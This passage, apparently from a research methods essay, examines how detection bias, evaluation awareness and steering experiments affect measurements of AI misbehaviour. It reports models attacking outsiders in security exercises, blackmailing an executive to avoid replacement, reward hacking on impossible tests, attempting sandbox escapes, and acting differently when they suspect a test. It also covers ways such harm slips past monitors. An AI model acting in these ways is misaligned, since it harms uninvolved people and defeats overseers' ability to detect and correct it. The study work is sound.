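Running several monitors on the same stored transcripts avoids these reactions, as does randomly assigning finished transcripts to reviewers who differ in strictness.

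#### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

Some machine learning methods train a classifier on data in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. Recorded incidents provide this kind of data if they are all genuine. The simplest methods assume that every positive case is equally likely to be labelled. Here, that means assuming detection has the same sensitivity regardless of the property, so these methods can't test whether detection depends on it.

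Chang and Wiens study medical data in which some groups of patients get fewer tests and anyone without a test counts as healthy. Their method alternates between estimating the missing outcomes and refitting the model, using the estimated chance of testing to adjust for the bias. It requires data on who was tested and a group variable that affects testing but not the disease. For AI models, that variable might be which team happened to review a deployment. It can't be the property under study, because the question is whether that property affects harm.

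### Bounds

If none of these methods is possible, researchers can calculate which true ratios are compatible with the records. Suppose there are no false flags and sensitivity is between 20% and 80% in each group. The detection ratio is then between 0.25 (20/80) and 4 (80/20). Dividing a recorded ratio of 4 by these limits gives a true ratio between 1 and 16.

| Assumed sensitivity in each group | Possible detection ratio | Possible true ratio if the recorded ratio is 4 |
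|---|---:|---:|
| 50% to 80% | 0.63 to 1.6 | 2.5 to 6.4 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.5 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.25 to 4 | 1 to 16 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.11 to 9 | 0.44 to 36 |

These ranges don't account for chance. With 60 incidents in one group and 135 in the other, the 95% interval for the recorded ratio is about 3.0 to 5.4, which widens the 20%-to-80% range to between 0.7 and 22. Reviewers can make the assumption of no false flags roughly true by checking every recorded incident, which takes much less work than searching for missed ones.

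The assumed range of sensitivity has to come from a source other than the incident records. In the running example, sensitivity without the property is 15%, so an assumed range of 20% to 80% would be wrong, and the resulting range of ratios would include the true ratio of 1 only at its edge.

Medical researchers have made similar calculations. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* describes a study in which Jackson and colleagues examined medical events that might explain why death rates differed between patients taking different antipsychotic drugs. They assumed that every recorded event was genuine and varied sensitivity from 25% to 75%, separately for patients who died and patients who survived. Sensitivity among the survivors seemed to affect the results more. Reporting the results for every combination they tested, as they did, shows readers which unknown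 matters most. Researchers can also plot the result against the size of the assumed error, as *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* does in a study of police searches.

Another kind of bound applies when researchers have a risk ratio from reviewed transcripts but suspect that something unrecorded affected which ones reviewers read. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* examines bounds that depend on two quantities in each group. The first, a, is how many times more common any level of the unrecorded feature can be in reviewed than in unreviewed transcripts, or the reverse. The second, b, is how many times the risk of harm can vary with that feature. The bias factor for the group is:

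a × b / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 3 in both groups, each factor is 9/5, or 1.8. A ratio of 4 among reviewed transcripts then implies a ratio of at least 4 / (1.8 × 1.8), or about 1.2, in the whole population. This assumes the unrecorded feature accounts for any remaining connection between review and harm.

#### The detection ratio that would explain the finding away

Readers may not agree on a plausible range for sensitivity, so researchers should also report how unequal detection would have to be to account for the whole association. Without false flags, that detection ratio equals the recorded risk ratio. A report on the running example could state:

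The recorded risk ratio was 4.0 (95% interval 3.0 to 5.4). If monitors were four times as likely to record harmful transcripts with the property as those without it, the property would have no association with harm. A threefold difference would lower the bottom of the interval to 1.

Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, a detection ratio of 4 is possible only if monitors catch at most 25% of the harm in transcripts without the property. If evidence shows that they catch more, unequal detection can't fully explain a recorded ratio of 4, even if nobody has measured sensitivity in transcripts with the property. For a recorded ratio of 10, the limit is 10%.

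A finding of no association also needs to be checked for differences in detection. If the recorded risk ratio is 1, but harmful behaviour is half as likely to be detected in models with the property as in models without it, the true risk ratio would be 2.

### Choosing a method

Researchers should first check the recorded incidents by hand to remove false flags, and can then use the first row of the table that fits their data. If more than one row fits, comparing the results may expose a false assumption.

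| What researchers have | Method | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| A random audit that includes unflagged transcripts | Inverse-probability weighting, with machine labels if they are informative | An estimate of the true risk ratio in the audited population, if reviewers recognise harm |
| Reviews of every kind of transcript, chosen for recorded reasons | Begg-Greenes or weights from a model of review | The same estimate, if no unrecorded reason affected who got reviewed |
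| Planted or independently found harm at each level of the property | Dividing by each group's own sensitivity | An estimate of the true risk ratio, if those cases resemble real harm |
| A change in detection that left behaviour alone | Joint model of harm and detection | Evidence that detection depends on the property, and a risk ratio only if the model's assumptions hold |
| Incident records only | Bounds and the detection ratio that would explain the finding away | A range of risk ratios, and a claim that the property predicts harm only if the whole range is above 1 |

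## Experiments that change the property

Weighting and bounds can at best recover the true association between a property and harm, which doesn't show that the property causes the harm. To test for causation, researchers raise or lower the property in a random half of their runs and leave the other half alone, so any systematic difference in harm must come from the intervention.

With language models, researchers can change the text or the activations. Changing the text might mean adding evidence to a transcript or inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning. Changing the activations usually means steering them or holding particular neurons at a fixed level.

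Random assignment removes confounding, but the intervention can still bias the judgement of which runs were harmful. Suppose that in 1,000 of 2,000 test runs, researchers make a model more likely to call its surroundings simulated, and a language-model grader then reads all 2,000 transcripts. The grader misses some harmful runs because of the model's excuses, but it never flags a harmless run.

| | Property raised | Left alone |
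|---|---:|---:|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful, according to the environment's logs | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged by the grader | 80 | 160 |

The logs show that the property halved detection and had no effect on harm. In the grader's figures, the property therefore appears to halve the rate of harm, which is 8% with the property and 16% without it. The detection ratio is 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.60. The same experiment can measure both effects if the researchers have a record of harm that doesn't depend on the grader.

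The best outcome to measure is an act that the test environment records automatically, such as deleting a file or publishing a package. Some harms, such as deceiving a colleague, must be judged by a grader. In those cases, people should check a random sample of runs from each half, including runs that the grader called harmless, and correct each half's results using the grader's error rates for that half.

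If the property also changes how often harm occurs, the harmful runs in the two halves may involve different kinds of harm. A difference in detection could then come from the kind of harm rather than the property. Editing only the relevant cue in the same harmful transcripts avoids this problem.

Interventions can also change more than researchers intend. An inserted sentence interrupts the model whatever its content, and a steering vector may represent several concepts at once. Researchers can measure how much of the effect comes from the interference itself by inserting a neutral sentence or making an equally large change to unrelated neurons.

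### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness can bias test results even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose two models each do harm in 2% of the runs they suspect are tests and 10% of the rest. If one recognises 20% of tests and the other 80%, their measured rates of harm are 8.4% and 3.6%, and the difference comes entirely from how often they recognise tests. In ordinary use, where both might suspect a test 5% of the time, both rates would be 9.6%.

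A model can also suspect that the systems around it are fake. This may raise the measured rate, since attacking an imaginary company hurts nobody. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for both suspicions in the reasoning of eight models. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who were not involved in the exercise.

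The researchers built 100 simulated security exercises and recorded which of five stages each model reached towards attacking an outsider. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates were 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. Each stage is something the model did, so the model's description of its actions affects these figures less than it would affect a general rating of its conduct.

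Anthropic's newer models therefore look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also identified the exercise as a possible test of alignment (whether they would behave as intended) much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

For recognition alone to explain a fall in Opus 5's attack rate from 60% to 1%, the model would need to recognise about 98% of the exercises as tests, assuming that recognition always prevents an attack. Counting the suspicions in its reasoning couldn't rule this out, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of alignment, though the question itself may have suggested the idea.

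GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, partly because some models also write that they are in a simulation during real use. OpenAI's replay study similarly found that models sometimes classify real conversations as tests.

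#### Changing awareness directly

To find out whether evaluation awareness makes models behave better, researchers have to change it. In earlier experiments, models steered towards awareness refused more harmful requests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* that a vector for awareness may overlap with the pattern of activity that produces refusals. Adding the vector could then raise refusals directly, even if awareness had no effect on them.

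They looked instead at individual neurons. In the reasoning of an open model, QwQ-32B, they compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned being tested with its activity in the rest of the text. They then fixed the neurons with the largest differences at their average activity in the other sentences. They repeated this on three versions of another model, OLMo 3. Before the change, the model said it suspected a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the test. Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%, while fixing 5,000 randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

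Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, mostly for reasons other than the loss of sentences about testing. Feng and colleagues selected questions on which the model wrote nothing about a test, both with and without the intervention. On these questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

To break down the fall in refusals, the researchers ran 440 questions three times under each of three conditions: no intervention, the plain intervention, and a version that preserved the neurons' contribution to the refusal pattern. The last two differ only in that contribution, so the difference in refusals between them measures its effect. The researchers split the rest of the fall according to whether the model had originally mentioned a test.

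| Source of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---:|
| Loss of sentences about being tested | 4% to 10% |
| Direct change to the refusal pattern | 48% to 57% |
| Weaker unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39% to 47% |

The first share is an upper limit because the intervention also weakened unstated awareness in runs that had mentioned a test. The margin of error for this share includes zero. The last share is an upper limit on the effect of unstated awareness. Attributing the whole fall to awareness would therefore overstate its effect by a factor of about two or more.

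On a set of harmful tasks for agents, a smaller intervention that fixed 1,000 neurons significantly reduced stated suspicion of being tested but left refusals near their original rate.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Joseph Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), cited by Feng and colleagues, in which changing the reasoning text also reduced refusals. The two results may both be right, because editing the reasoning can change everything the model writes afterwards, and models may differ in how much they rely on that text. Feng and colleagues traced the causes of refusal in only one model. They also measured refusal of benchmark requests, as judged by GPT-4o mini, which is very different from measuring whether an agent attacks a stranger.

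Heidari and colleagues studied only models' statements. For four of their six models, their awareness probe tracked written signs of awareness no better than a random direction. Yet steering along the probe's direction raised the judge's score for written awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero. At high steering strengths, some models produced empty or broken responses. Heidari and colleagues excluded these responses, which a grader might otherwise count as harmless.

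### Emotion vectors

The steering experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues come closer to harmful behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Activity along the "desperate" vector rises sharply as the model reasons about its situation and decides on blackmail.

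That rise alone could be a by-product of the decision. The researchers therefore steered the model, which blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. They used an early version of the model, and the released version rarely blackmails, so the 22% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the affair to blackmail the executive. A grader that counted only blackmail would have recorded this as an improvement.

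The same two vectors affected *reward hacking*, which means passing a test without doing the task it is meant to check. The researchers set programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

The intervention also changed how visible the cheating was. With "calm" reduced, the model's reasoning included outbursts in capital letters and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some runs the reasoning looked composed and methodical. A monitor that relied on visible distress would catch more of the cheating caused by reducing "calm", which could make a lack of calm look like the only danger. The code is better evidence in these tasks, because any program that passes every test must have exploited the tests.

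Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Their clearest measurements of effect size come from the harmless preference experiment. Steering with the "hostile" vector lowered the model's preference for the steered activities by an average of 303 points on the preference scale, more than "blissful" raised it. Across 35 vectors, the size of each vector's steering effect closely followed its original correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85).

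*Gemotions*, an informal replication on the open model Gemma 4 31B, gives figures for blackmail:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---:|
| "Calm" added | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| "Desperate" added | 89% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 91% |

The order of the rates is the same as in Claude, and *Gemotions* treats the difference between the highest and lowest rates as proof of a causal effect. But with 100 runs in each condition, the 95% interval for that difference runs from just below zero to about 18 percentage points. For "desperate" compared with no steering, the interval runs from about −6 to 12 points. The rate without steering was also already high, which left little room for an increase.

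Researchers also dispute what the vectors represent. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that they alter Claude's output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in living things. The steering results don't depend on the answer, because a vector can increase cheating whether or not it represents an emotion. The label matters when researchers use it to predict how the model will behave in a new situation, because that prediction relies on an analogy with people that may not hold.

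### Stated belief in a simulation

In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 voiced some belief that the situation was fake in every one of its 123 severely harmful runs (82% of 150). How well this belief predicts harm depends on how often the model also voiced it in the other 27 runs. The belief would be a perfect predictor if it appeared in none of them, and would not distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones if it appeared in all of them. The two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs. They were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the environment was simulated, and less likely to do harm when they did, so the belief is not enough by itself to produce harm.

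The absolute rates are also probably too high, because an automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in real use. The replication can't show what the models would do after mistaking a real environment for a fake one.

To test whether the belief caused the behaviour, Anthropic took the real transcripts, changed the evidence at a chosen point, and let the model continue from there many times. A language model graded the continuations. The tool results after that point were simulated, so nothing reached the internet.

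For Mythos 5, the researchers added signs that the network was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, these signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside its intended environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. The signs clearly changed what the model said, so the unchanged behaviour doesn't simply mean that the intervention failed.

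The experiment could have missed a small difference. If each condition had 50 replays, a rate of 45% in both would leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the difference. Since the signs changed the stated belief in 77% of replays, the effect among those replays could still be up to about 25 points. A model that stopped only because it thought the target might be real would have shown a much larger change.

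Stronger interventions had a larger effect, and what stopped one model did not always stop another.

| Model and outcome | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Mythos 5: continued by its original route | Explicit statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% |
| Research model: backed off within ten actions | None | 5.5% |
| | Neutral text added to its reasoning | 14% |
| | Text in its reasoning saying the environment was real | 100% |
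| | Text in its reasoning saying it was simulated | 0% |
| Opus 4.7: acted against the real company | None | 69% |
| | Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| | Operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

A statement in the research model's reasoning that the situation was real made it back off 100% of the time, at least when Anthropic wrote the statement. This should be compared with 14%, the rate after Anthropic inserted neutral text that did not mention reality, rather than with the 5.5% rate without any inserted text. Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but evidence about whether it had permission changed its behaviour.

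Even after the explicit statement, Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays. Anthropic also found that a reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since reading it. Without the reminder, the model never stopped.

#### AISI's edits

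Järviniemi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the incident in AISI's own evaluation, where Mythos 5 had called the person it was attacking a simulated persona. During long tasks, the system periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary so that the text stays short enough for the model to read. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and inserted up to 16 pieces of information that either suggested or stated that the person was real and unconnected with the exercise.

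They then had Mythos 5 continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate runs, they used the same summaries but asked it directly about the person and the limits of the exercise. It took about four edits on average before Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits.

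Someone who used the answers to measure the model's beliefs would have seen those beliefs change a lot while its behaviour stayed the same. The answers may also depend on the question. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

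Adding a section with instructions not to attack to the summary had a much larger effect. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% interval about 3% to 31%).

AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5 from continuing as planned. The placement of the evidence may account for much of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the most recent tool result and replayed a few turns, while AISI edited a summary that the model read before up to 50 turns of work. The edited summary also contained information that suggested the opposite. Putting the same statement in both positions, for the same number of turns, would test this explanation. The incidents also differed, so placement may explain only part of the conflict.

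Of these runs, between 11% and 57% of those in which a model attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. A monitor that flagged only attacks in which the model discussed possible harm would therefore vary about fivefold in sensitivity between models, even if every attack did the same damage.

### Biased reasoning across models

Anthropic also compared whole models, using 12 scenarios designed to draw out biased reasoning. It ran each scenario five times per model, and a grader scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias. The replication also included six of these models, as did a separate test of whether they would try to leave a *sandbox*, the closed environment in which an agent is supposed to work.

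| Model | Average bias score | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 4.7 to 5.9 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 4.6 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 had a worse bias score than Mythos 5 but did severe harm about a quarter as often. Across the six models, the rank correlation between the bias score and severe harm is about −0.5, so more biased models tended to do severe harm less often. The correlation between the bias score and attempted escapes is about +0.6. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which outcome they chose.

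Neither correlation means much with only six models. In a group this small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability would take about 29 independent models, but these six all come from one developer, and successive versions probably share much of their training.

The models also differ in capability. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave in their reasoning was a practical obstacle. The newer Anthropic models and two of OpenAI's mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.6 was not in that study, but its low rate of severe harm could also reflect less skill rather than more restraint. If so, biased reasoning would appear harmless in models too weak to act on it.

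The bias measure may not be reliable enough to rank models this close together. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in models' answers about whether the person in their incident was real. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model they compared, including Opus 4.8, yet it scores slightly better than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's scale. A gap of about half a point, based on 60 runs per model, could easily be due to chance. The two measures also cover different things, since Anthropic's grades reasoning during a task and the other counts arguments in answers to a question.

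Comparing bias scores between runs of one model in the same scenario would remove differences in skill and training. The grader should not see what happened after the reasoning it scores, because seeing that an argument led to an attack might make it score the argument more harshly.

#### Changing the property through training

Unlike editing a transcript, training can change a model's lasting tendencies. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with an average bias score of about 5.2 and continued its training in two ways. The version that became Mythos 5 ended at about 4.1. The other received more exercises that rewarded appropriate behaviour, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible, and ended at about 2.8.

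Both versions have the same starting point, so comparing them is much better than comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos 5. The comparison shows that training can reduce biased reasoning. To show that this reduces harm, researchers would need to run the security exercise on both versions. Even if the version with extra training caused less harm, the training might have made it more cautious directly, and the fall in biased reasoning might be a side effect.

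A second training experiment did measure harmful acts. Anthropic had trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs (margin of error roughly 26% to 52%). Eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never attacked. This is good evidence that such training can lead to serious harm in that scenario. It doesn't show that a model's natural rate of reward hacking predicts attacks, because none of the production models attacked, whatever their tendency to cheat.

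### Predictors and causes

A property can cause harm without predicting it. If nearly every run has the property, it can't distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones, even if no harm would occur without it. This could be true of Mythos 5's stated belief that it is in a simulation. Comparing its runs might then show no link between the belief and attacks, while an experiment that removed the belief could prevent many attacks.

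Steering can also find causes that hardly matter in ordinary use, because it can push activity to levels the model rarely reaches on its own. Suppose steering at some strength raises the rate of harm from 20% to 70%, but natural activity is that strong in only one run in 10,000. The property would then add 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate of harm. In 10,000 runs, a monitor for activity that strong would flag one run and miss almost all of the roughly 2,000 harmful ones.

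A property can also be a useful warning sign without causing harm, as in the earlier example of doubt on difficult tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using emotion vectors as warning signs, with closer scrutiny when "desperate" activity spikes. Their steering results make the idea more plausible, but its usefulness depends on how often such spikes precede harm in unsteered runs and how often they occur without harm. Researchers would have to measure both in runs selected without looking at the vector.
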